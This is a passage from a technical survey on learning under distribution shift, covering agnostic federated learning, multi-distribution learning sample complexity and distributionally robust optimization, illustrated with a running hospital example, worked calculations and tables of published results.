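The guarantee so far lets the mix of patients differ freely between hospitals, but it assumes one labelling rule. Hoffman, Mohri and Zhang (2017), in *Multiple-Source Adaptation for Regression Problems*, extend it to outcomes that involve chance, provided that patients with the same measurements have the same risk everywhere. Their 2018 paper has a theorem for probability forecasts that drops this condition, but the combined probabilities may not add up to 1. If all patients with a lactate level of 3 die at one hospital and survive at another, the combination in that theorem gives such a patient a 100% chance of death and a 100% chance of survival. If the two probabilities have to add up to 1, no forecast has a cross-entropy below $\log 2$ at both hospitals, even though each hospital's own predictor has a loss of zero. For forecasts that add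 up to 1, their guarantee weakens as the difference between the hospitals' outcome probabilities grows.

Mohri and colleagues allow the outcomes to differ because they promise less. In their *agnostic federated learning*, the learner has labelled records from every source and chooses a predictor from $H$ that minimises the agnostic loss

$$\max_{\lambda\in\Lambda}\;\sum_i\lambda_iR_{P_i}(h),$$

where $\Lambda$ is the set of allowed weights. If all mixtures are allowed, this is the largest source risk. (With neural networks the same objective usually goes by the name group DRO.) The guarantee is relative to the best predictor in $H$, whose worst-case risk may still be high if the sources conflict.

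Their example of how pooled training can fall short has only one kind of patient. All of them die at the first hospital, and half of them die at the second. A predictor is then a single number $p$, the chance of death that it gives to everyone. Its cross-entropy is

$$-\log p\ \text{ at the first hospital and }\ -\tfrac12\log p-\tfrac12\log(1-p)\ \text{ at the second.}$$

With equal numbers of records, three quarters of the pooled patients die, so pooled training gives $p=3/4$. The loss is then $\log\frac43$ at the first hospital and $\frac12\log\frac43+\frac12\log4=\log\frac{4}{\sqrt3}$ at the second. At $p=1/2$, the loss is $\log2$ at both hospitals. This is the lowest possible loss at the second hospital, so no predictor has a smaller worst loss.

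| Method | Chance of death | Loss at first hospital | Loss at second hospital | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 75% | 0.29 | 0.84 | 0.56 |
| Lowest worst loss | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The gap between the worst losses is $\log\frac{2}{\sqrt3}$, or about 0.14, and no amount of data removes it. But the table also shows why someone might prefer the pooled predictor, since the minimax predictor's loss at the first hospital is more than twice as high. The minimax predictor gives each outcome probability 1/2 because the second hospital's outcomes are so hard to predict that this hospital alone determines the minimax solution.

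### The smallest source sets the guarantee

With finite samples, the learner can only compute each source's average loss on its records. Mohri and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every predictor in $H$ and every allowed mixture satisfy

$$R_{Q_\lambda}(h)\le\widehat R_\lambda(h)+2\,C(\lambda)+M\rho+M\sqrt{\frac{s(\lambda)}{2m}\log\frac{N_\rho}{\delta}} .$$

Here $\widehat R_\lambda(h)$ is the weighted average of the losses on the source records, $M$ is the largest possible loss and $m$ is the total number of records. The term $C(\lambda)$ measures how easily the class can fit random noise. There are infinitely many mixtures, so the proof uses a finite list of $N_\rho$ of them, chosen so that every allowed mixture is within $\rho$ of one on the list.

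The new ingredient is the *skewness*,

$$s(\lambda)=m\sum_i\frac{\lambda_i^2}{m_i},$$

where $m_i$ is the number of records from source $i$. If the target has the same proportions as the training data, the skewness is 1 and the bound is the usual one for $m$ records. For other mixtures the data are worth only about $m/s$ records. Over all mixtures, the skewness is largest when all the weight is on the smallest source, and it then equals $m/\min_i m_i$. The data are then worth only as many records as the smallest source has.

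Their first experiment uses the Adult data, a set of 32,561 census records, 413 of them for people with doctorates. If the two sources are people with doctorates and everyone else, the skewness is $32{,}561/413\approx79$, and the sampling-error term is about nine times as large as for ordinary training. If the researchers knew that people with doctorates would never be more than half of the target, the skewness would fall to about 20. The sampling-error term would then match that of ordinary training on about 1,600 records, instead of 413.

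The bound also gives a reason not to use too many sources. If each of a million phones counts as its own source, the guarantee depends on the phone with the least data. Mohri and colleagues suggest grouping similar phones. They also add a penalty for mixtures far from the training proportions, which limits the influence of very small sources.

### Training against the worst mixture

Their algorithm treats the problem as a game between a learner, who controls the predictor's parameters $w$, and an opponent, who controls the weights $\lambda$. In each round:

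1. Draw a random record from each source and compute the loss and its gradient there.
2. Move $w$ a small step in the direction that lowers the $\lambda$-weighted loss.
3. Raise each $\lambda_i$ in proportion to the loss on source $i$, then adjust the weights to the nearest ones that are allowed.

The final predictor uses the average of $w$ over all rounds. In the example with two hospitals, suppose both weights are 0.5 and $p$ is 75%. The losses are 0.29 and 0.84, so a step size of 0.2 raises the weights to about 0.56 and 0.67. The adjustment then subtracts the same amount from both so that the weights sum to 1, which leaves 0.45 and 0.55. At the solution of the game, the second hospital has all the weight.

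If the loss is convex in $w$, the expected gap between the predictor's worst loss and the best possible one shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt T$ after $T$ rounds, so halving the gap takes four times as many rounds. Drawing from every source makes each round expensive when there are many of them. A cheaper version draws one source at random with probabilities $\lambda$ and uses only its record to update $w$, but its gradients are usually noisier. (How few records suffice when the learner can choose which source to draw from is a separate question.)

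Mohri and colleagues used three tasks to compare the method with pooled training. The first, Adult, is to predict whether someone earns more than \$50,000 a year. The second is to tell shirts, pullovers and T-shirts apart in Fashion-MNIST images, with each type of clothing as its own source. The third is language modelling on film dialogue and news-style documents. It is scored by perplexity, the exponential of the cross-entropy, for which lower is better.

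| Data | Worst source, pooled | Worst source, agnostic | Overall, pooled | Overall, agnostic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (accuracy) | 69.6% | 71.5% | 82.1% | 80.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST (accuracy) | 71.2% | 74.5% | 81.8% | 82.3% |
| Text (perplexity) | 97.0 | 86.3 | 68.2 | 80.0 |

The worst source improved in all three cases, but the overall result got worse for Adult and the text data. The trade-off on Adult looks poor. Among 10,000 people like those in the data, about 127 have doctorates, and the agnostic model classifies two or three more of them correctly but misclassifies roughly 200 more of the others. That makes sense only if the model might be used mainly on people with doctorates, or if equal treatment of the two groups is important enough to justify the extra errors. On the clothing images, the overall result did not get worse, though results for shirts varied a lot between runs.

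### Phone keyboards and language models

Ro, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Communication-Efficient Agnostic Federated Averaging*, adapted the method to networks of millions of phones. The original algorithm could need hundreds of thousands of rounds of communication, so they grouped the phones into a few sources and had each phone take many training steps before reporting back. In a live test, they trained a Spanish keyboard model on about 141 million sentences from 1.5 million phones. The sources were Argentina, the United States and a group of other Latin American countries.

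| Perplexity (lower is better) | Argentina | Other Latin American countries | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 56.0 | 50.5 | 44.2 |
| Argentine phones only | 55.0 | 62.2 | 52.8 |
| Agnostic training | 53.4 | 60.6 | 52.2 |

Ro and colleagues present this as a success because perplexity fell in Argentina, the hardest source for the pooled model. But the highest of the three perplexities, which the method is supposed to minimise, rose from 56.0 to 60.6. The pooled model was a possible solution with a lower worst loss, so the training did not find the minimum. The agnostic model's scores are close to those of the model trained only on Argentine phones, which suggests that the weights moved almost entirely to Argentina and did not move back when perplexity rose on the other sources.

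Their simulations gave better results. On posts from the programming forum Stack Overflow, the worst perplexity fell slightly, from 53.1 to 52.7, but perplexity on questions rose from 43.4 to 52.7. On handwritten characters from high-school students and census workers, the worst accuracy rose from 82.6% to 84.9%, while accuracy on the census workers' characters fell by only 1.4 points.

Developers of large language models face a similar choice when they decide how much web text, code and other material to train on. *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) describes a method that chooses the proportions to minimise the largest excess loss (loss above a reference level) on any source. Large models are usually trained on each text only once, so the weights may not settle until training has used much of the data, and the computation required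 can be prohibitive.

Cortes, Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Modular Learning of Robust Generative Models*, return to combining existing predictors. They keep a small language model for each source fixed and train a light network, the *gate*, that sets each model's weight based on the text. The gate should minimise the combined model's largest KL divergence from any mixture of the sources. This divergence is the model's cross-entropy on the mixture minus the lowest cross-entropy that any model could reach. In their tests on Wikipedia, code and web text, the gated model could beat a single model trained on everything when fitting one source conflicted with fitting another.

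They also prove that if $k$ sources have no texts in common, a combination with fixed weights has a divergence of at least $\log k$ from some source, even if every small model is perfect. They present the gate as a way to overcome this limit, but the gated model faces it too. It is a single probability distribution over texts, so it must give the texts of some source a total probability of at most $1/k$, and its divergence from that source is then at least $\log k$. The limit matters little for long texts. With ten sources and a text of 1,000 words, it is about 0.002 per word.

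### Targets outside the mixture set

One objection to the mixture assumption is that real targets are rarely exact mixtures of the sources. For example, if the target hospital's laboratory uses different chemicals, its readings may not match any mixture of the source hospitals' readings.

The usual reply is that the guarantee weakens gradually as the target moves away from the mixtures. Mohri and colleagues add one term to their bound on the risk:

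$$M\,\min_{\lambda\in\Lambda}\sum_{x,y}\big|Q(x,y)-Q_\lambda(x,y)\big| .$$

If 4% of the target's patients are of a kind found in no source and the rest are a mixture of the sources, the sum is at most 0.08, which adds at most 8 percentage points to the bound for error rates. If the target is a children's hospital and all the sources treat only adults, the sum is 2 and the bound is useless.

Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Multiple Source Adaptation and the Rényi Divergence*, measure the distance by ratios of probabilities instead. Under a shared labelling rule, the distribution-weighted combination satisfies

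$$R_Q(h)\le\big[d_\alpha\,(\varepsilon+\delta)\big]^{\frac{\alpha-1}{\alpha}}M^{\frac1\alpha}\qquad\text{for any }\alpha>1,$$

where $d_\alpha$ is the exponential of the Rényi divergence between the target and the nearest mixture. It is 1 if the target is a mixture and larger otherwise. As $\alpha$ grows, $d_\alpha$ approaches the largest ratio between an input's probability at the target and in the mixture, and the bound approaches that ratio times $\varepsilon+\delta$. If no kind of patient is more than three times as common at the target as in some mixture, source predictors with a 5% error guarantee a target error of about 15%.

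They also show that this bound is nearly the best possible. For a predictor with a 5% error, one can construct a target in which the patients it gets wrong are about three times as common. But the bound is infinite if the target includes any kind of patient that no source has. With 4% new patients, it gives no guarantee, while the bound with the sum of differences still gives one.

Researchers can also bring more targets into the family by splitting the sources. Suppose that the target's patients are older on average than those at any source hospital, but patients of the same age are alike everywhere. The target is then a mixture of age groups, though not of hospitals. However, splitting leaves fewer records in the smallest source, which weakens the guarantee. If a hospital with 10,000 records has only 300 patients over 90, a guarantee for all mixtures of its age groups is only as strong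 as one based on 300 records.

To get a number from any of these bounds before deployment, researchers have to assume a limit on the target's distance from the mixtures.

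## How many examples it takes to do well on every source

The bounds in the previous section take each source's records as given, so the smallest source limits the guarantee. In multi-distribution learning, the learner can often ask any hospital for more records, and the question is how many it needs in total to find a predictor $h$ with

$$\max_i R_{P_i}(h)\;\le\;v+\varepsilon,\qquad v=\min_{h'\in H}\max_i R_{P_i}(h').$$

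The left-hand side is the agnostic loss with all mixtures allowed, so $h$ also has risk at most $v+\varepsilon$ on every mixture of the hospitals.

The simplest method takes the same number of records from every hospital. Learning from one hospital takes on the order of $d/\varepsilon^2$ records, so $k$ hospitals take about $dk/\varepsilon^2$. A learner that chooses where to sample as it goes needs about $(d+k)/\varepsilon^2$. With $d=100$, $k=50$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, and ignoring constants and logarithms, this learner needs 15,000 records instead of 500,000. That is 5,000 more than the 10,000 needed for one hospital.

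### Why equal sampling wastes records

Suppose there are 100 types of patient, a patient's type determines the outcome, and $H$ contains every way of labelling the types, so that $d=100$. One of the 50 hospitals treats 51 types in equal numbers. Each of the others treats a single type that no other hospital treats. The learner knows all this except which hospital treats the 51 types.

About 120 records from the varied hospital will include the types of some 90% of its patients. A learner that must take the same number of records from every hospital therefore needs 120 from each, or 6,000 in total. A learner that can choose how many to take from each hospital starts with two from each. The two patients are of the same type at 49 hospitals, and at the varied hospital they differ with 98% probability. If they differ, the learner takes 118 more records there, for a total of 218 across all hospitals.

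When two hospitals treat similar patients, records from one also help at the other, so taking a fixed number from each collects the same information twice. To avoid this, the learner has to choose how many records to take from each hospital while the data is being collected. Awasthi, Haghtalab and Zhao (2023) point out in *Open Problem* that a learner with records collected in advance still needs $dk/\varepsilon^2$ of them.

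### When one rule is perfect everywhere

The first results were for the realizable case, in which some rule in $H$ makes no errors at any hospital. Blum, Haghtalab and colleagues (2017), in *Collaborative PAC Learning*, start with an easier version that lets each hospital have its own predictor:

1. Pool equal numbers of records from all the hospitals and find a rule that fits them, using enough records that its average error is at most $\varepsilon/4$.
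2. At least half of the hospitals then have an error of at most $\varepsilon/2$, since otherwise the average would be higher.
3. Test the rule on roughly $1/\varepsilon$ new records from each hospital. Hospitals where it passes keep it.
4. Repeat with the remaining hospitals.

With 50 hospitals this takes at most six rounds. Each round needs about $d/\varepsilon$ records for learning and $k/\varepsilon$ for testing, so the total is $(d+k)/\varepsilon$ up to logarithmic factors. In the running example that is 1,500 records, compared with 50,000 for equal sampling.

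A single predictor for all the hospitals is harder to find. A vote among the rules from the different rounds may fail, because later rules may do badly at hospitals that dropped out early. Blum and colleagues therefore keep sampling from every hospital. They group the hospitals by how many of the rules so far have failed there, and make sure each new rule does well at most hospitals in every group. By the end, at least 60% of the rules have an error of at most $\varepsilon/6$ at any given hospital. When a majority vote is wrong about a patient there, at least half of all the rules are wrong, including at least a sixth of these accurate ones. The vote's error is therefore at most six times $\varepsilon/6$, or $\varepsilon$.

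When $k$ is at most of order $d$, this takes about $\log^2k$ times as many examples as learning for one hospital. In *Tight Bounds for Collaborative PAC Learning via Multiplicative Weights*, Chen, Zhang and Zhou (2018) reduced the factor to $\log k$.

### Learning as a game

If no rule is perfect, this test no longer works. An error of 12% at some hospital may be a failure or the best that any rule can do, and the learner does not know $v$. Later work, beginning in 2022 with Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao, in *On-Demand Sampling*, uses the same kind of game between a learner and an opponent as Mohri and colleagues, except that the opponent's weights on the hospitals also determine where the next records come from. The version in Zhang, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning*, works like this:

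1. Every hospital starts with weight $1/k$, and the learner collects a first batch of records.
2. The learner finds the predictor in $H$ with the lowest weighted average loss on the records so far.
3. The opponent estimates the predictor's loss at each hospital from a few new records, multiplies the hospital's weight by $e^{\eta\cdot\text{loss}}$ for a small step size $\eta$, and rescales the weights to add up to 1.
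4. If some hospital's weight has at least doubled since the last batch, the learner collects more records, so that each hospital's total is proportional to its highest weight so far.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat for about $\log(k)/\varepsilon^2$ rounds. The final predictor is a random choice among the predictors from all the rounds.

If $h_t$ is the predictor in round $t$ and $w_{t,i}$ is the weight of hospital $i$, then

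$$\max_i\frac1T\sum_t R_{P_i}(h_t)\;\le\;\frac1T\sum_t\sum_i w_{t,i}R_{P_i}(h_t)+\varepsilon\;\le\;v+2\varepsilon .$$

The first inequality is a standard property of this way of updating weights. Over enough rounds, the opponent does almost as well as if it had put all the weight on the single worst hospital from the start. The second holds because the learner's choice in each round is within $\varepsilon$ of the best predictor in $H$ for that round's weights. Some predictor in $H$ has a risk of at most $v$ at every hospital, so the best predictor's risk is at most $v$ under any weights. Running the game with $\varepsilon/2$ in place of $\varepsilon$ gives the guarantee.

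### Closing the gap

The learner finds a good predictor by playing the game, but it uses a lot of data if it collects $(d+k)/\varepsilon^2$ new records in each of about $1/\varepsilon^2$ rounds. The running example would then need 1.5 million records, three times as many as equal sampling.

Haghtalab and colleagues found the optimal rate for a finite class, with $\log|H|$ in place of $d$. They also proved that no method can beat $(d+k)/\varepsilon^2$ by more than logarithmic factors. An infinite class must first be reduced to a finite list of representative rules, which takes about $d/\varepsilon$ records from every hospital and reintroduces a term containing $dk$. Awasthi and colleagues avoided that term, but their bound has a worse dependence on $\varepsilon$, and they asked as an open problem whether $(d+k)/\varepsilon^2$ was possible. In December 2023, Zhang and colleagues showed that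 it was, and Peng (2023) independently showed the same in *The sample complexity of multi-distribution learning*.

| Method | Records, up to constants and logarithms | $d=100$, $k=50$, $\varepsilon=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Equal sampling | $dk/\varepsilon^2$ | 500,000 |
| Haghtalab and colleagues, 2022 | $(d+k)/\varepsilon^2+dk/\varepsilon$ | 65,000 |
| Awasthi and colleagues | $d/\varepsilon^4+k/\varepsilon^2$ | 1,005,000 |
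| Peng | $(d+k)/\varepsilon^2$ times a slowly growing factor | 15,000 times that factor |
| Zhang and colleagues | $(d+k)/\varepsilon^2$ | 15,000 |

Zhang and colleagues save data by reusing old records in step 2. The number of records their learner needs is about $(d+k)/\varepsilon^2$ times the sum of the hospitals' highest weights. The weights in any one round add up to 1, but the highest weights could add up to nearly $k$ if each hospital held nearly all the weight in turn. The hardest part of the proof rules this out. Roughly, a weight takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ rounds to rise from one eighth to one quarter, and at most eight hospitals can have a weight of one eighth or more at the same time. Since the game lasts only about $\log(k)/\varepsilon^2$ rounds, the number of hospitals that ever reach one quarter is at most of order $\log k$. A more careful version of this argument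 handles the smaller weights.

Peng reduces the number of rounds instead. The game needs fewer rounds if a predictor's losses at different hospitals are close together, and a cruder run of the same algorithm can find such predictors. One such step reduces the number of examples needed from $(d+k)/\varepsilon^4$ to $(d+k)/\varepsilon^3$. Using the improved algorithm for the crude runs lowers the exponent of $1/\varepsilon$ to $8/3$, and further repetitions bring it as close to 2 as desired. But Peng's algorithm takes exponential time, while the algorithm of Zhang and colleagues needs only ordinary training on weighted data.

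The figure of 15,000 shows how the number of records needed scales and is not a recommendation for how many to collect. With the constants in Zhang and colleagues' published algorithm, the first batch alone would need about 8 trillion records in this example.

### Why the answer is a random choice or a vote

The game usually outputs a random choice among several rules in $H$ rather than a single rule. Suppose that one rule in a large class is perfect everywhere, and each of the others errs on 40% of patients at one hospital and on none elsewhere. Choosing at random among 50 rules that fail at 50 different hospitals gives an expected error of 0.8% at each of those hospitals. A learner that must return a single rule with an error below 10% at every hospital has to find the perfect one.

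Zhang and colleagues prove that this requirement can eliminate the entire reduction in sample size. For some problems, any method that returns a single rule from $H$ needs on the order of $dk/\varepsilon^2$ records, even if it can choose which sources to sample.

Randomness is awkward in a hospital because two patients with identical measurements may get different predictions. A majority vote avoids this, but its error can be up to twice as high, because at least half of the rules are wrong whenever the vote is. If $v$ is 12% and $\varepsilon$ is one percentage point, Haghtalab and colleagues guarantee a worst error of 13% for the random choice and 25% for the vote. *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning* (Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet, 2026) cites a proof that removing the randomness is computationally hard. If the loss is convex in the model's parameters, the learner can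 avoid randomness by averaging the parameters from all the rounds.

### How often the learner has to go back

Choosing where to sample takes time. The algorithm of Zhang and colleagues may need new records in every round. In the running example, that means about 100 requests even ignoring the logarithm, while a hospital network might manage three.

Haghtalab, Montasser and Qiao (2025), in *Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling*, show that three can be enough for much of the saving if some rule is perfect everywhere:

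| Rounds of sampling | Records, up to constants and logarithms | $d=100$, $k=50$, $\varepsilon=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $dk/\varepsilon$ | 50,000 |
| 3 | $(d\sqrt k+k)/\varepsilon$ | 7,600 |
| About $\log k$ | $(d+k)/\varepsilon$ | 1,500 |

In general, $r$ rounds multiply the $d/\varepsilon$ term by a factor between roughly $k^{1/r}$ and $k^{2/r}$. The lower bound comes from problems in which the hospitals differ in difficulty by large steps. Suppose one of 100 hospitals needs 1,000 records, ten need 100 and the other 89 need 10, and the learner cannot tell a harder hospital from an easier one until it has as many records from it as the easier one needs. With three rounds, the learner can take 10 records from every hospital, then 100 from each of the 11 that need more, then 1,000 from the hardest, for a total of 3,100. With two rounds, the best it can do is take 100 from every hospital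 and then 1,000 from the hardest, for a total of 11,000. With one round, it has to take 1,000 from every hospital, for a total of 100,000.

If no rule is perfect, about $\sqrt k$ rounds are enough to get the full reduction in examples, up to logarithmic factors. For 50 hospitals, that is about 7 rounds instead of 100. The learner plays the same game but draws somewhat larger batches than the current weights require, so the weights can change more before it needs another batch.

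That paper left open whether the number of rounds can be much smaller than this, growing only with powers of $\log k$ and $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. Haghtalab and colleagues give evidence that the usual approach will need more rounds than that. They study an abstract version of the game in which the learner can evaluate only weightings that its records already cover. If $\varepsilon$ is below about $1/k$, any such method needs a number of rounds that grows as a power of $k$, unless it gives up nearly all of the saving in records. They suggest that Peng's algorithm might avoid this limit because it also uses the records to discard rules from $H$.

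### Noisy outcomes

Doing well on every source takes $(d+k)/\varepsilon$ records if some rule is perfect and $(d+k)/\varepsilon^2$ if nothing is known about the outcomes. Real hospitals probably fall in between, with one best rule for all of them and some randomness in every outcome. For a single hospital, moderate randomness of this kind adds little to the number of records needed. If each outcome disagrees with the best rule a quarter of the time, learning still takes only about $d/\varepsilon$ records. One might therefore hope that $(d+k)/\varepsilon$ records are enough for many hospitals.

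Hanashiro and colleagues prove that this is impossible, even if each hospital can have its own predictor. With that noise level, the learner needs at least on the order of

$$\frac d\varepsilon+k\cdot\min\Big\{\frac1{\varepsilon^2},\frac d\varepsilon\Big\}$$

records. The second term is the cost of checking a rule at every hospital. To tell an error of 25% from one of 26%, the learner needs on the order of 10,000 records, just as it would to tell apart two slightly different biased coins. If it already had a nearly optimal rule for that hospital, it could compare the two rules with far fewer records, but learning such a rule from the hospital's own data costs $d/\varepsilon$.

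In the running example, the bound is about 6,000 records instead of the hoped-for 1,500. At $\varepsilon=0.01$ it is about 510,000, while learning a separate rule for each hospital takes about 500,000, so the hospitals gain essentially nothing by working together. If each predictor has to come within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible error at its own hospital, and the learner does not know that error, the bound increases by a term of order $k\sqrt d/\varepsilon$, or another 5,000 records at $\varepsilon=0.1$.

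## If the target lies close to the training distribution

To use the mixture assumption, a learner must know which hospital each training record came from. The alternative is to pool the records into one training distribution $P$ and assume only that the target $Q$ is not too different from it. The target family is then a ball,

$$U=\{Q:\;D(Q,P)\le\rho\},$$

where $D$ measures how far apart two distributions are and the radius $\rho$ sets how much shift the guarantee covers.

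*Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Duchi and Namkoong, 2018) recommends this approach when nobody knows in advance which groups matter. For example, speech recognition is less accurate for people with minority accents, but a collection of recordings may not say who has which accent. Learning for every distribution in a ball around the training distribution requires no group labels. It also requires no data from the target, whereas most methods that reweight training data to resemble a target need at least some unlabelled data from it.

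The choice of $D$ determines which distributions the ball contains. Under one kind of distance, an imaginary adversary can change how common each type of patient is, while under another it can change the patients themselves.

### Reweighting patients

An *f-divergence* compares $Q$ with $P$ through the ratio $L(z)=Q(z)/P(z)$, the factor by which patients of type $z$ become more or less common:

$$D_f(Q\,\|\,P)=\mathbb{E}_P[f(L)],$$

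where $f$ is convex and $f(1)=0$. The choice $f(t)=t\log t$ gives the KL divergence, and $f(t)=(t-1)^2$ gives the *chi-squared divergence*, the average squared distance of the weights from 1.

*Information-Theoretic Generalization for Set-Input Optimization-Valued Objectives* (2026) points out that, on a finite set of records, the adversary chooses one weight per record after seeing the losses. The weights must average 1, and in a chi-squared ball of radius 0.5 their squares can average at most 1.5. A group that makes up 10% of the training patients can then make up at most 31% of the target patients, while a group that makes up two thirds can become the whole target. For the 10% group to become the whole target, the radius would have to be at least 9. Reweighting cannot add a type of patient that has probability zero under $P$, whatever the radius, so a children's hospital lies outside every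 chi-squared ball around data on adults.

Finding the worst weights looks like a problem with one unknown per record, but it reduces to a problem with a single unknown $\eta$. For the chi-squared ball,

$$\max_{Q\in U}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]=\min_{\eta}\Big\{\eta+\sqrt{1+\rho}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_P\big[(\ell-\eta)_+^2\big]}\Big\},$$

where $(\cdot)_+$ replaces negative values with zero. To see that the left side can't be larger, take any allowed weights $L$ and any $\eta$. Since the weights average 1,

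$$\mathbb{E}_P[L\ell]=\eta+\mathbb{E}_P[L(\ell-\eta)]\le\eta+\mathbb{E}_P[L(\ell-\eta)_+]\le\eta+\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_P[L^2]}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_P[(\ell-\eta)_+^2]},$$

and $\mathbb{E}_P[L^2]$ is at most $1+\rho$. Duality theory supplies the other direction. Only losses above $\eta$ count in this formula, so robust training amounts to controlling the tail of the losses. If the loss is convex in the model's parameters, the whole expression is convex in the parameters and $\eta$ together.

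When the ball is small enough that all the worst-case weights stay above zero, the formula simplifies to the average loss plus $\sqrt\rho$ times the standard deviation of the loss. Suppose a model gives every patient a 10% chance of death, and 10% of patients die. The cross-entropy is 0.1 for survivors and 2.3 for those who die, so the average is 0.33 and the standard deviation is 0.66. With $\rho=0.5$, the worst-case loss is 0.79, which occurs when the share of deaths rises from 10% to 31%.

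The KL divergence gives an especially simple training method. *Distributionally Robust Deep Learning using Hardness Weighted Sampling* (Fidon, Ourselin and Vercauteren, 2020) penalises the adversary for divergence instead of fixing a radius. The worst-case weight on each record is then proportional to $e^{\beta\ell}$, where a larger $\beta$ means a smaller penalty. The method draws records in proportion to these weights and otherwise trains as usual. In the example with $\beta=1$, a patient who died would be nine times as likely to be drawn as one who survived.

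### How the balls compare with mixtures

| Target family | What defines it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtures of the sources | The source of each training record | Any proportions of the known sources |
| f-divergence ball | A radius | Limited changes in how common existing patients are |
| Wasserstein ball | A radius and a cost of changing one patient into another | Limited changes in the patients themselves |

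Neither of the first two families contains the other. Suppose one hospital supplied 1% of the pooled records and treats patients that no other hospital treats. A target identical to that hospital is a mixture with all its weight on that hospital, but its chi-squared divergence from the pool is 99, so it lies outside any small ball. A modest increase in the share of elderly patients within every hospital fits in a small ball but may not match any mixture. The ball also allows outcomes to change among patients with the same measurements, because the adversary can give more weight to those who died than to those who survived.

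The two families coincide if all patients from one hospital must have the same weight and the radius is large enough to allow every set of proportions. They also coincide if every training record counts as its own source, since a chi-squared ball of radius $n-1$ around $n$ records contains every possible weighting of them.

A learner can cover all mixtures without knowing the sources by guarding against a larger family of distributions, but the worst-case risk over that family can be much higher. If $k$ sources contribute equally to the pool, no patient is more than $k$ times as common in a mixture as in the pool. The family of all distributions with this property contains every subpopulation that makes up at least $1/k$ of the patients. As Zhou and Liu (2026) explain in *Rademacher Complexity for Distributionally Robust Learning*, the worst-case risk over this family is the average loss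 on the worst $1/k$ of the data. Suppose a predictor errs on 8% of patients at each of ten hospitals. Its error is 8% on every mixture, but its worst-case error over the larger family is 80%, because the family includes a target made up of the 8% of patients it gets wrong and another 2% it gets right.

### Robust training can rank classifiers like ordinary training

Hu, Niu and colleagues found a more basic problem. In *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (2018), they prove that when the loss is classification error, ranking predictors by their worst-case error over an f-divergence ball gives the same order as ranking them by their ordinary error.

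Suppose a predictor errs on a share $R$ of the training patients. The adversary gains only by making those patients more common. Because $f$ is convex, the cheapest way to do so is to give all of them one weight and everyone else another. Raising the error rate from $R$ to $q$ then requires a chi-squared divergence of

$$\frac{(q-R)^2}{R(1-R)} .$$

With a ball of size 0.5, the worst-case error is therefore

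$$q=R+\sqrt{0.5\,R(1-R)} .$$

An error of 5% becomes about 20%, and 8% becomes about 27%. The worst-case error rises with $R$ until it reaches 100% at $R=2/3$, and it stays there for predictors with a higher $R$. Other f-divergences give different formulas but rank predictors in the same order, because raising the error rate to $q$ uses less of the radius when the rate starts closer to $q$. The result holds for any hypothesis class, and also when $R$ is the error on a finite set of records.

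Of the two predictors from the beginning, the one that errs on 30% of cases everywhere does better in the worst case over mixtures. Over the ball, however, its worst-case error is 62%, compared with 56% for the predictor that averages 25%, which pooled training also favours. This is because the worst-case error over the ball depends only on how many errors a predictor makes, not where they occur.

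In practice, developers train with a smoother loss, such as cross-entropy, and only measure classification error afterwards. Hu and colleagues prove a second theorem for this case. If the learner knows $P$ exactly and can choose any predictor, robust training has a solution that classifies every patient the same way as the best classifier for the training distribution. The two models' forecasts can still differ. Suppose all patients have identical measurements and 10% of them die. The ordinary model forecasts a 10% chance of death and the robust model forecasts 31%, the highest death rate in the ball. Both forecasts are below 50%, so both models classify the patients as survivors. If 30% of patients die, the adversary can raise the death rate to 62%, but the robust forecast stops at 50%, where the loss is the same whether a patient lives or dies.

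A third theorem covers finite data and restricted classes. For models with a single numerical output, any point where robust training settles is also a point where ordinary training with a steeper loss could settle. A steeper loss penalises bad mistakes more heavily, which makes the model sensitive to outliers. For example, a few records with the wrong outcome can have a large effect on it.

### Restricted classes, other losses and groups

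The third theorem still allows robust training to help in some cases. With a steeper loss and a restricted class, such as linear models, training may produce a different classifier, which may do better on some group. Duchi and Namkoong report that their method often improved results on hard subpopulations, usually with moderately worse average performance. But by the first theorem, any classifier with a higher ordinary error than the pooled classifier also has a worst-case error over the ball at least as high as the pooled classifier's. An improvement for one group therefore doesn't mean that the method lowered the worst-case error it was designed to reduce.

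The objection is also weaker if something other than classification error matters. A doctor who uses the predicted probabilities directly may care about the difference between 10% and 31%. In regression, where the training and test loss are usually the same, Hu and colleagues accept that a steeper loss can give real robustness, though they warn about outliers.

Their own remedy is to restrict the adversary. They divide the records into groups and require all records in a group to have the same weight, which gives the mixture family with a limit on how far the proportions can move. For a chi-squared ball that is not too large, the worst-case error becomes

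$$R+\sqrt{\rho}\,\sqrt{\sum_g p_g\,(R_g-R)^2},$$

where $p_g$ is the share of group $g$ and $R_g$ is the error there. With two equal groups of domains and $\rho=0.5$, the predictor that errs on 30% of cases everywhere stays at 30%, and the other rises from 25% to 43%. The order is now the reverse of the order under ordinary error.

Hu and colleagues compared the methods on eight datasets using linear models and KL balls of size 0.5. In the main comparison each class was its own group, so the proportions of the classes could change. These are four of the results:

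| Dataset | Ordinary error: pooled | Ball | Groups | Error on worst class proportions: pooled | Ball | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood | 22.4% | 26.7% | 33.4% | 62.3% | 53.5% | 36.7% |
| Adult | 15.3% | 15.4% | 18.7% | 30.4% | 30.4% | 19.1% |
| Satimage | 25.2% | 30.8% | 32.2% | 39.5% | 47.9% | 39.6% |
| Letter | 14.3% | 15.2% | 19.3% | 36.6% | 34.7% | 22.5% |

Training against the unrestricted ball gave a higher ordinary error than pooled training on all eight datasets, and hence a higher worst-case error over the ball, which it was meant to reduce. It reduced the error on the worst class proportions for Blood and Letter, though the Blood results varied a lot between runs. The grouped version reduced that error on seven of the eight datasets, but it performed worse on the original data and needs the group labels that a ball was meant to make unnecessary.

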